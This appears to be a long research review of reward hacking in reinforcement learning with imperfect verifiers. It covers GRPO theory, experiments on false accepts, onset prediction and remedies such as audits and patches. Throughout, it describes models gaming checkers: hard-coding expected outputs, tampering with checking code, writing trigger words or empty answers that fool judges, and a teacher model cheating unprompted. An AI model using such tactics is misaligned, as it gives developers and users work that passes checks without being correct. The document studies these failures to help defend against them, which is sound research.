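The ideal policy under a KL penalty has the same false share as the base policy on each prompt, but real training takes a limited number of gradient steps on weights that all prompts share. Some researchers think these steps at worst preserve the base policy's errors and may remove them. Zhang's coding models fit this view, since their false share hardly changed during training. Others think the steps can favor false accepts over correct answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, GRPO raised the false share from 56.2% to 97.8%.

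### Competing types of answer

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) makes a mathematical case for the first view. It groups a model's possible outputs for a prompt into recurring types, such as different ways of solving the problem, and treats GRPO as a competition among them. As in natural selection, types with above-average rewards tend to spread and the others tend to die out.

In this model, the checker passes a correct output with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, whatever its type. The outcome depends on the difference between the two, known as Youden's index:

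J = τ − f

A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that passes right and wrong outputs equally often has J = 0, and one that passes wrong outputs more often has a negative J.

Let w be the probability that an output is wrong and s the pass rate. With very large groups, GRPO gives correct outputs an average advantage that is J/√[s(1 − s)] higher than that of wrong ones. If the training steps are small, w changes at the rate

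dw/dt = −η · J/√[s(1 − s)] · [w(1 − w)]² · (C + W)

where η is the learning rate, C is the chance that two random correct outputs are of the same type, and W is the same chance for two wrong outputs. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong outputs die out, and a noisy checker only makes this slower. If J is below zero, correct outputs die out, and at exactly zero there is no systematic change. With a KL penalty, w settles at a balance point instead, which is below its base value when J is positive and above it when J is negative.

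Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. They ran each program on a full set of tests and then flipped the verdicts at random, at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems before training. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | Wrong outputs passed | Correct outputs rejected | Held-out accuracy |
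|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results support the predicted switch at J = 0. The runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about that.

The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, and the rate formula explains why. At the starting accuracy, the formula gives an initial push 2.3 times as strong when all the errors are false rejects as when none are. With all false rejects, only about 4% of outputs pass, and GRPO gives rare passes a large weight. Rad and colleagues instead cite their results for late training to explain the difference, but those results predict faster progress for the checker with no false rejects, which did worse here.

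The collapse at J = −0.1 is also larger than expected from the formula. The initial push away from correct answers is only about a fifteenth as strong as a perfect checker's push toward them. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun writing answers longer than the token limit. Their software gives such answers a reward of zero, which lowers the effective J.

### A blind spot that always passes

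The experiments flipped each verdict independently, so no wrong program could pass every time. Outputs in a blind spot, however, pass as often as correct ones. On the easy prompt from the earlier examples, J is 0.999 because it averages over all wrong outputs, and nearly all of them fail. For outputs in the blind spot alone, J is zero, so the reward does nothing to replace them with correct outputs.

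J also falls as training removes the wrong outputs that fail. If the ratio of false accepts to correct outputs on the easy prompt stays the same, a third of the remaining wrong outputs are in the blind spot when 99% of outputs pass, and J is 0.67. At a pass rate of 99.9%, J is 0.17. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to vary over time, but if J approaches zero this way, the share of outputs that are wrong levels off at the share in the blind spot instead of falling to zero.

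A model can become less accurate even when J starts close to 1. In the earlier example, where a single false accept was twice as common as the correct program, J starts at 0.998. Gradient ascent makes the false accept displace the correct program, whose probability falls from 0.1% to about 0.02% by the time 90% of outputs pass.

Rad and colleagues found the same pattern among correct answers. When J is positive, the most common type of correct answer at the start eventually displaces the others. In their equations, correct answers differ from wrong ones only in their chance of passing. Wrong answers in a blind spot that pass as often as correct ones therefore behave like another correct type, and they displace the others if they start out the most common.

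If the checker rejects some correct outputs, a blind spot that always passes has an advantage over an equally common type of correct answer. If the checker passes the blind spot's outputs only half the time, they tend to spread while the overall pass rate is below 50% and die out once it rises above 50%. This fits the earlier result from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where passing the trigger answers only half the time prevented a collapse.

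### When the hacked share grows

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* drops the assumption that all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass. It calls false accepts "hacks" and tracks the *hacked share*, q, the false share pooled over all prompts under the current policy. The checker passes every correct output, so the pass rate is s = a + b, where a is the probability of a correct output and b is the probability of a hack.

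The expected reward is just a + b. Exchanging correct outputs for hacks leaves it unchanged, and the pass rate and hacked share can rise together. Because a = s(1 − q), accuracy falls while the reward rises whenever

s · dq/dt > (1 − q) · ds/dt

For example, suppose the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, and the hacked share of passing answers starts at 50%. If the hacked share rises to 60%, accuracy still improves, from 20% to 24%, but if it rises to 70%, accuracy falls to 18%.

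Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the three groups of outputs share the model's weights. Let g_G, g_H and g_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct outputs, hacks and rejected outputs, so each one is the direction in which changing the weights raises that group's log-probability fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the odds of a hack against a correct output change at the rate

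d/dt ln(b/a) = s(1 − s) · [ (g_H − g_G)·(g_G − g_N) + q · |g_H − g_G|² ]

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The first term in the bracket is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when a change that favors correct outputs over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct outputs. For example, if correct answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and hacks are shorter still, learning to write shorter answers could help hacks most. When leakage is negative, it works against hacks.

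The second term is *hack bias*, which is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of passing outputs. If the gradients stay the same, a larger share of hacks makes hack bias stronger, which can increase that share further.

The simplest case has one correct output, one hack and one rejected output, each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above 50%. It would shrink on the easy prompt, where it starts at 0.5%.

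That threshold doesn't carry over to models whose outputs share weights. In simulations of a simple policy with shared weights, a hacked share that started at 30% grew, and accuracy rose at first and then fell. Accuracy improved in the run that started at 10% and declined throughout the run that started at 50%.

The language-model experiment used a task that made hacking easy. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning but a correct ending, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Because hacks were common from the start, the experiment shows that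 training amplified a common error but provides little evidence about rare ones.

The growth condition applies only at one moment, because the gradients change as the model trains. It also assumes exact gradients, a fixed checker and fixed prompts. It concerns the pooled hacked share, which can rise even if the false share stays constant on every prompt, as it did across the three invented prompts.

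### Wrong answers shared across prompts

Changing shared weights for one prompt also affects the answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer.

The 64 prompts asked for the product of two digits between 2 and 9, and the model answered with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the checker always passed the correct answer and one particular wrong answer out of the 99 possible, or about 1%. This rate counts every wrong answer equally, however often the model writes it. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one prompt to all 64.

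The base model was first trained to occasionally write wrong answers that the checker accepts. It was right 44.1% of the time, and its false share, averaged over prompts, was 12.8%. Reinforcement learning was then run at several learning rates, and the smallest rate that came within 0.1 percentage points of the best reward was selected. When every prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, the false share fell to 2.5% and accuracy rose to 97.4%. When all 64 prompts shared one, the false share averaged 16.0% and accuracy rose only to 84.0%. But false shares in the ten shared-answer runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that training amplified the error.

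The difference comes from the prompts on which the checker rejects the answer. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer "37" on every prompt, and the checker passes "37" on a fraction u of them. If the advantage is the reward minus the pass rate s, "37" has an advantage of 1 − s where it passes and −s where it fails. If every prompt affects the shared weights equally, the overall push on "37" is proportional to

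u(1 − s) − (1 − u)s = u − s

When the overall pass rate is 50%, training makes "37" less likely if the checker passes it on a quarter of prompts and more likely if the checker passes it on three quarters. This threshold rises with the pass rate, so an answer that training encouraged early on can become less likely later. Training never discourages an answer that passes on every prompt.

In practice, the model isn't equally likely to give the same wrong answer everywhere, and prompts differ in how much they affect each other. Li and colleagues therefore replace u with a weighted fraction:

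u_eff = (total weight of prompts where the answer passes) / (total weight of all prompts)

Each prompt's weight is the probability of the answer on that prompt times the overlap between the answer's gradients on the two prompts. If the model rarely writes "37" where the checker rejects it, those rejections have little effect. When Li and colleagues started from a base model that was almost equally likely to give the shared answer on every prompt, training suppressed the answer even when the checker passed it on half the prompts.

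This calculation predicts the direction of the effect from other prompts better than it predicts the size. It got the direction right for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the ones it includes.

Step size also had a large effect. The table shows how many percentage points the false share changed from the base model, averaged over ten runs. The first four rows use exact gradients, and the last three use GRPO with groups of eight.

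| Method | Learning rate | Each prompt has its own wrong answer | All prompts share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Exact gradients | 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients | 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Exact gradients | 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −10.2 | −3.2 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −7.7 | +86.9 |

Sharing the wrong answer led to a higher false share in every row of the table, but the learning rate determined whether the false share rose or fell overall. With a shared wrong answer, the average final reward from the checker was at least 99.6% of the maximum at every learning rate, so it gave no indication of when the false share had risen.

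To confirm that shared weights caused the difference, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same model on each prompt. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, the copies' false share fell by 9.0 points and their accuracy reached 95.9%. Each time the number of prompts sharing an answer doubled, the false share rose by 2.1 points in the ordinary model but by only 0.2 points in the copies, an increase not distinguishable from zero.

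A KL penalty limits how much training can raise or lower the false share, so it can reduce either the harm or the benefit of training. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, a penalty with β = 0.3 kept the false share at its base level and reduced final accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues also tested a checker that passed two wrong answers on every prompt, where one answer was the same for all 64 prompts and the other was specific to each prompt. They compared removing the shared answer with removing the prompt-specific ones. Each fix eliminated 64 errors, so counting errors would not distinguish them, but removing the shared answer led to accuracy after training that was 8 points higher at a learning rate of 0.001 and 38 points higher at 0.003.

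These results suggest an explanation for the conflict between earlier experiments, although Li and colleagues tested only a two-layer model with planted wrong answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, copying the hint passed on every prompt, so the reward never discouraged it. The false accepts in Zhang's experiments came from gaps in individual tasks' tests, so by this account training should have reduced them, but their share stayed about the same. Li and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis and propose measuring u_eff on Zhang's released outputs.

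Real models also use the same method on different prompts, such as writing code that handles only the tested inputs, even when the resulting programs look different. The small model could reuse only identical two-digit strings across prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly uses of the same method would reinforce each other.

### Correcting for random errors

If the checker's errors are random, a developer can adjust the rewards for them. Cai and colleagues assume a fixed τ and f, as Rad and colleagues do. If the policy is correct with probability c, its pass rate is

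s = f + J · c

If f and J are fixed and J is above zero, the pass rate can rise only if accuracy rises. Random errors therefore multiply the average gradient by J, which shrinks it without changing its direction, at least before GRPO rescales the rewards.

Their *backward correction* reverses the formula by replacing each verdict, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, with (verdict − f)/J. If the checker passes 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. The corrected reward then averages exactly 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. Dividing by a small J makes individual rewards very noisy.

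The *forward correction* avoids this division and needs only the false-reject rate. In the same example, it gives each pass a weight of 0.2 and each fail a weight of −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for correct outputs and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the expected update still points in the right direction.

Neither correction has any effect if a developer applies it before GRPO's usual normalization, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update, so their comparison with uncorrected GRPO also changes the normalization. That change may account for some of the gain.

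In one test, the simulated checker passed 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% after training without a correction. It rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The fall without a correction is hard to reconcile with the theory of Rad and colleagues, because J was 0.75 for one group of formats and 0.35 for the other.

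Cai and colleagues present this as a test of patterned errors, but only the false rejects followed a pattern. Wrong answers had the same 20% chance of passing in every format. The simulation gave the same verdict whenever the same text appeared, but long solutions seldom repeat word for word.

When false accepts follow a pattern, f depends on which wrong outputs the policy writes. For a fixed τ, a small change in the pass rate is then

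ds = J · dc + (1 − c) · df

The second term allows the pass rate to rise without any gain in accuracy, as wrong outputs move into the blind spot. The corrections don't remove this incentive. In the example with 20% false rejects, wrong outputs in a blind spot that always passes each earn 1.29 under the backward correction, while correct outputs average 1. Under the forward correction, they each earn 0.2, while correct outputs average 0. Both corrections only shift and rescale the verdicts, so outputs that pass more often still earn more on average.

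Cai and colleagues also tested the forward correction with a real rule-based checker for mathematics. They estimated its false-reject rate by sending some rejected answers to a second language model. With the correction, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.1% accuracy, compared with 41.1% with uncorrected rewards. Their estimate assumes that every answer the checker accepted was correct, so it can't detect false accepts. That assumption is reasonable for a strict answer matcher but would be poor for a lenient language-model judge.

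Estimating a separate f for each kind of wrong output would require gold labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that if nothing else is known about which answers are correct, the training record can't guarantee a reduction in hacks without a loss of correct answers. The prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients would be the same if the hacks were the correct answers and vice versa, so an adjustment that helped in one case would do harm in the other.

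The paper's remedy is to *audit* some of the passing outputs by checking whether they are really correct. Each update then includes a correction that makes the audited hacks less likely. The correction omits any change that would slow the rise in the pass rate, so probability moves from hacks to correct answers. In the digit-replacement task, the correction raised accuracy on test prompts to 97.2% with every passing output audited, and to 95.2% with a quarter audited. Audits were easy there because a program could check every digit, but a developer whose unit tests have gaps may need people to read the code.

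## Which blind spots does training find, and how soon?

The growth conditions above show whether the false share rises or falls, but not how soon a rare mistake becomes common. That also depends on how often the mistake earns a reward at the start, which several experiments measured in 2026.

### Counting rewarded mistakes

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only reward. The researchers tracked 14 known patterns of empty answer, such as a stray symbol or a bare claim to be correct. The model almost never wrote these unprompted, so they first fine-tuned it on a mixture of its own correct answers and the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting models so that a pattern's share didn't depend on how easily it fooled a judge.

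Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers measured how often the starting model wrote each pattern (its *propensity*) and the share of 471 problems on which the judge passed it. Multiplying the two gives the pattern's blind-spot mass b. Multiplying b by the 256 samples in each training step gives the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded responses per step that contain it.

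The 36 main runs used seven judges and no KL penalty. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, or 76,800 samples. Every ten steps, the model answered 100 evaluation problems twice. A pattern's *onset* was the first evaluation at which wrong, accepted answers of that type were at least five percentage points more common than at the start and remained so at the next evaluation.

In 12 runs, at least one pattern reached onset, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge passed most often was first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the model wrote most often was first in two.

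Those 12 runs share just three starting models, and the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers therefore ran a harder test with only two patterns, which together made up 3–3.8% of the examples. In each pair, the model wrote one pattern more often and the judge passed the other more often. They trained each pair twice, and the table shows the first run of each:

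| Winner: written × passed | Other: written × passed | Exposures | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% × 61% | 0.6% × 90% | 3.3 and 1.4 | step 82 | step 60 |
| 2.5% × 69% | 0.7% × 86% | 4.3 and 1.5 | step 62 | step 40 |
| 1.4% × 90% | 1.9% × 30% | 3.2 and 1.4 | step 84 | step 60 |

The pattern with the higher exposure won all six runs. The researchers had recorded each prediction before training.

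### From the first false accept to a takeover

The predicted steps come from a line fitted to the 12 winners in the main runs:

ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 · ln(exposure)

Because the slope is close to −1, doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halves the time to onset. The product of exposure (b) and time to onset is about 280, so onset comes after about 280/b samples. A 50% chance of drawing the pattern once and having it pass takes 0.69/b samples, about 1/400 as many. The winners were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before onset, because training was already making them more common.

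By this formula, a pattern with b = 1% takes about 107 steps to reach onset. A pattern with b = 0.1%, as on the invented prompts, would take about 1,150 steps, or 290,000 samples. That is an extrapolation, since no pattern with b below 0.75% reached onset in the main runs. The two-pattern runs also suggest that the formula predicts onset too late, because onset came at 62–73% of the predicted step in all six.

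In another run, the researchers used a judge known to be exploitable to train a model that had never seen the planted patterns. In 76,800 samples, the model wrote five responses that fit any of the 14 patterns, and none of the patterns took over. Even if the judge would have passed all five, the model's exposure was below 0.03. At that rate, the formula puts onset beyond step 10,000, after almost three million samples.

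Five responses were therefore too few to start a takeover in one small model at one length of training. In a much longer run, five could be enough. The detectors also look only for known patterns, and the researchers warn that larger models may find others.

### Why hard prompts matter

High exposure did not always lead to an onset. The researchers trained on a hard set of problems, which the original model solved 16.6% of the time, and an easy set, which it solved 76.1% of the time. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, seven had an onset only on the hard set, and none had one only on the easy set. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 had no onset on the easy set.

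GRPO's baseline explains most of this. Early in training, the exploitable judges passed about 20% of responses to hard problems, so each pass had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they passed about 64%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. As with the shared answer "37", training also reinforces a pattern on average only if it passes more often than the model's other responses. A pattern that passes 60% of the time is therefore reinforced on the hard set and slightly discouraged on the easy one.

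A score that includes this comparison predicts exploitation better than exposure does:

propensity · (pattern's pass rate − s) / √[s(1 − s)]

Here s is the overall pass rate at the start. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, this score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. The researchers treated this as a secondary analysis, and the score's advantage over exposure comes from the easy problems.

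The comparison also explains why the first pattern to take over may not last. Once one pattern fills most of each group, the overall pass rate approaches that pattern's own pass rate, and only a pattern that passes more often can then spread. In three of the four runs behind the first two rows of the table, the other pattern reached onset 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth run, the model had stopped writing the other pattern, so the first one stayed. Exposure before training therefore predicts which pattern takes over first, but not always which one persists.

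### When a higher starting rate does not mean an earlier onset

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) reached a conclusion in *SimHack* that seems to contradict this. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, using checkers with one of two flaws. One accepted programs that passed tests the model had written itself, and the other accepted programs that reproduced the examples in the prompt. The data cover 325 runs and more than 19 million samples, and the default KL coefficient was 0.001. Onset here means the first step at which at least half of the samples are hacks.

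A model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach onset than one that rarely did. The same model could also reach onset early or late depending on the *recipe*, including the order of the prompts, the number of samples per prompt and the learning rate. More samples per prompt tended to make onset earlier.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also found that the starting rate is not enough, since propensity alone predicted only two of 12 winners. Exposure also takes into account how often the checker passes the pattern and how many samples each step contains. Including the sample count fits the effect of extra samples that Deng and colleagues found.

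The starting rates also measure different things. In the experiments where models could write their own tests, Deng and colleagues counted failed attempts to cheat, and correct programs with bad tests, as hacking. A failed attempt earns no reward for passing, and a correct program would have passed anyway, so a model could have a high hacking rate but low exposure. Two models may also differ in how often they write correct programs, which changes how much more reward a successful hack earns than the group average.

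Prompt order had a large effect on onset, even though it does not change average exposure for a given starting model. With four orders that Deng and colleagues designed to delay hacking, onset came 96.6% later, on average, than with four ordinary ones. The figure of 280 rewards must therefore depend on the recipe. Exposure is good evidence about which pattern will dominate under one recipe, but it cannot give an onset time that holds for every recipe.

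The effect of difficulty is also harder to reconcile. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy prompts brought onset earlier than many alternatives did, although it should delay onset if hacks gain most on hard prompts. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard prompts late in training, where few correct programs compete with the hacks. That could explain why hacks take over rapidly once the hard prompts arrive, but it doesn't obviously explain why onset comes earlier.

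### Simulating a run before paying for it

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict onset for a new recipe without using the model's weights. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else. At every step, it draws simulated samples, computes their advantages and uses effects learned from real runs to update the probabilities on all prompts.

They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight recipes for the larger one. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The median of five real runs differed from the median of five other runs of the same recipe by 23.5% on average. Both errors are zero for one recipe, probably because its runs never reached onset, in which case the paper records the final step. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

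Even a developer who does several full runs can therefore misjudge the next one badly. The simulator takes less compute, but it needs labeled hacks from earlier runs, so it can't reveal a blind spot that nobody has identified.

In the runs with examples in the prompt, ordinary buggy programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they took over. This fits the account in *Wrong the Same Way*, since a particular bug may pass on only one task, but a model can hard-code answers on any task that shows them. A total count of false accepts can therefore mislead a developer about which kind of error will spread.

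### A little cheating in earlier training data

The patterns in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* came from deliberate fine-tuning, but ordinary training data can also create a blind spot. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both its solution and the program that checks it, so it could pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the program. The gold reward checked the answer against the original puzzle.

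The researchers collected 15,599 passing solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of them, or roughly 190, had passed by tampering. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter kept these examples because it kept any solution that passed.

Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. When the resistant models were fine-tuned on the collected solutions before GRPO, cheating still started near zero, but it later peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Gold reward fell as cheating spread. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B barely cheated after the same fine-tuning.

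The timing is close to what we would expect from how often the model is rewarded for cheating. If the fine-tuned model cheated on 1.2% of puzzles and each step contained 256 samples, it would earn about three rewards per step by cheating. At that rate, the formula from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* predicts that exploitation would begin near step 90. Khalifa and colleagues saw models begin to exploit the checker within 100 steps. The models, tasks and learning rates all differ, so the agreement may be partly luck.

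The earlier data also affected which blind spot the models used. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always replaced the checking code, as in the examples it had seen. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat without those examples always changed the puzzle instead, so that an answer it could compute became correct.

To test the effect of the share of cheating examples, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Cheating emerged sooner with larger shares. Qwen2.5-3B's final cheating rate was about 19% with the 5% share and roughly half with the 10% and 20% shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three.

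They conclude that the share of cheating examples matters, rather than the number. But every dataset in this test had 2,000 examples, so the share and the number rose together and the test can't separate them. Comparing the two experiments is more informative. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 among 2,000. This suggests that the share matters more than the number, although the larger dataset also gave the model far more practice at solving puzzles honestly.

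Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout the later GRPO run. Gold reward reached about 78%, the best result of any remedy in the study. This filter needs a gold reward, but only once, on a fixed set of examples.

### Trigger words: collapse, plateau or nothing

Whether training finds a false accept depends partly on how often it earns a reward. The damage also depends on what else changes when the model writes answers that are falsely accepted. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a checker that also passed any answer containing a chosen word. In the final scores that Gupta and Joshi collect, a model trained with a perfect checker got 85.6% of problems right. Accuracy leveled off at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python".

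The models learned different habits depending on which word was rewarded. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. One rewarded for "python" wrote code that it had no way to run and then made up the result. Once nearly every output contains the trigger and passes, the reward no longer improves the arithmetic, so the model keeps whatever skill remains.

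The third outcome, in which training leaves the trigger alone, is the earlier case of a word that passes only half the time. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's starting frequency multiplied by its *conditional advantage*, which is roughly how well outputs containing the trigger do compared with the rest of their group. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a similar score was better than exposure at predicting which pattern spreads.

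A blind spot can also include answers that are nearly right. When the checker passed any answer close enough to the correct one, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, or 12,800 samples. Accuracy then leveled off, since attempts at the correct answer still benefit from the tolerance.

Some checkers with lopsided errors caused a collapse where the symmetric checker caused only a plateau, even though the symmetric checker made more errors. A plausible reason is that a one-sided tolerance rewards aiming away from the correct answer, while a symmetric one keeps that answer at the center of the accepted range.

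Chance also affects which blind spots training finds. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained models against a 30-billion-parameter judge without showing them any way to fool it. Training collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K, although only the random seed differed within each set. According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the collapsed MATH runs settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. Outputs that exploit a blind spot can therefore become common without anyone planting them, if ordinary sampling produces them often enough.

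Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), who planted eight biases in language-model judges. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Someone who stopped checking at step 100 could have missed biases that training exploited later.

### Does a stronger checker prevent a takeover?

A checker can be more accurate overall and still be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared a judge fine-tuned to check mathematics with the model it came from. On ordinary answers from the policy, the fine-tuned judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on right and wrong answers) was 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original. Yet on hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge passed two of the empty patterns on more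 than 60% of problems, while the original passed them on 13% and 37%. There was no takeover in any run with a third judge, which passed none of the patterns on more than 0.4% of problems.

Training a judge on its own failures can reduce collapses. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their judge to reject outputs that had fooled it, and none of the 20 runs against the improved judge collapsed. On MATH, collapses fell from five in ten runs to none, which is unlikely to be chance, but the drop from three to none on GSM8K could be. Gupta and Joshi report that a fresh search still found outputs that fooled the improved judges 9–31% of the time, so the fine-tuning had not removed every blind spot.

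Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a less extreme kind of failure. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge decides whether a response meets each one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured how many a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected:

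| Training judge | Medical, start → end | Science, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages are the share of passes that are false, so part of the rise may come from the same Bayes effect that makes late passes suspect in repeated sampling. As the model learns to meet the easier criteria, the remaining ones are harder, and a pass on a harder criterion is more likely to be false.

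However, an outside benchmark shows that part of the decline was real. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with their own rubrics, the model trained on medical questions with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Wrong credits under the weak judge grew in the same way in tests with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

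The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. The most common mistake was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them.

Even an accurate judge can enforce only the criteria in the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that judges comparing responses without a rubric preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts, even though the strong judge was used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had made responses more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including particular content.

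### What happens after a patch

A developer who discovers an exploit can make the checker reject it, but other blind spots remain. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* repeated four runs, each with one pattern blocked. Two of the repeats blocked the pattern that had taken over the original run, and another pattern took over only 10 steps later than the first had in one case and 20 in the other. The other two repeats blocked the pattern that the judge passed most often, and the pattern that had taken over originally did so again.

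Exposure predicted the winner in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge passed the pattern with the highest exposure 30% of the time, but it already passed 26% of the model's ordinary responses. The model could therefore gain almost nothing by using that pattern, and one with lower exposure but a higher pass rate won instead. A developer choosing what to patch should rank patterns by exposure, discount those that pass about as often as ordinary responses, and rerank the remaining patterns after each patch.

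Another option is to use a perfect checker some of the time. Gupta and Joshi describe how *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* alternated between its faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept writing the trigger word. If an expert has to read the output to give a perfect verdict, checking half of all training steps would rarely be practical.

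Errors are easier to repair when they belong to particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang audited 16 samples per task before training and could predict from them which tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false accepts. The same audit would be less reliable for a trick that works on every task, because the trick might not appear in any of a given task's 16 samples and could still earn hundreds of rewards over a whole run.
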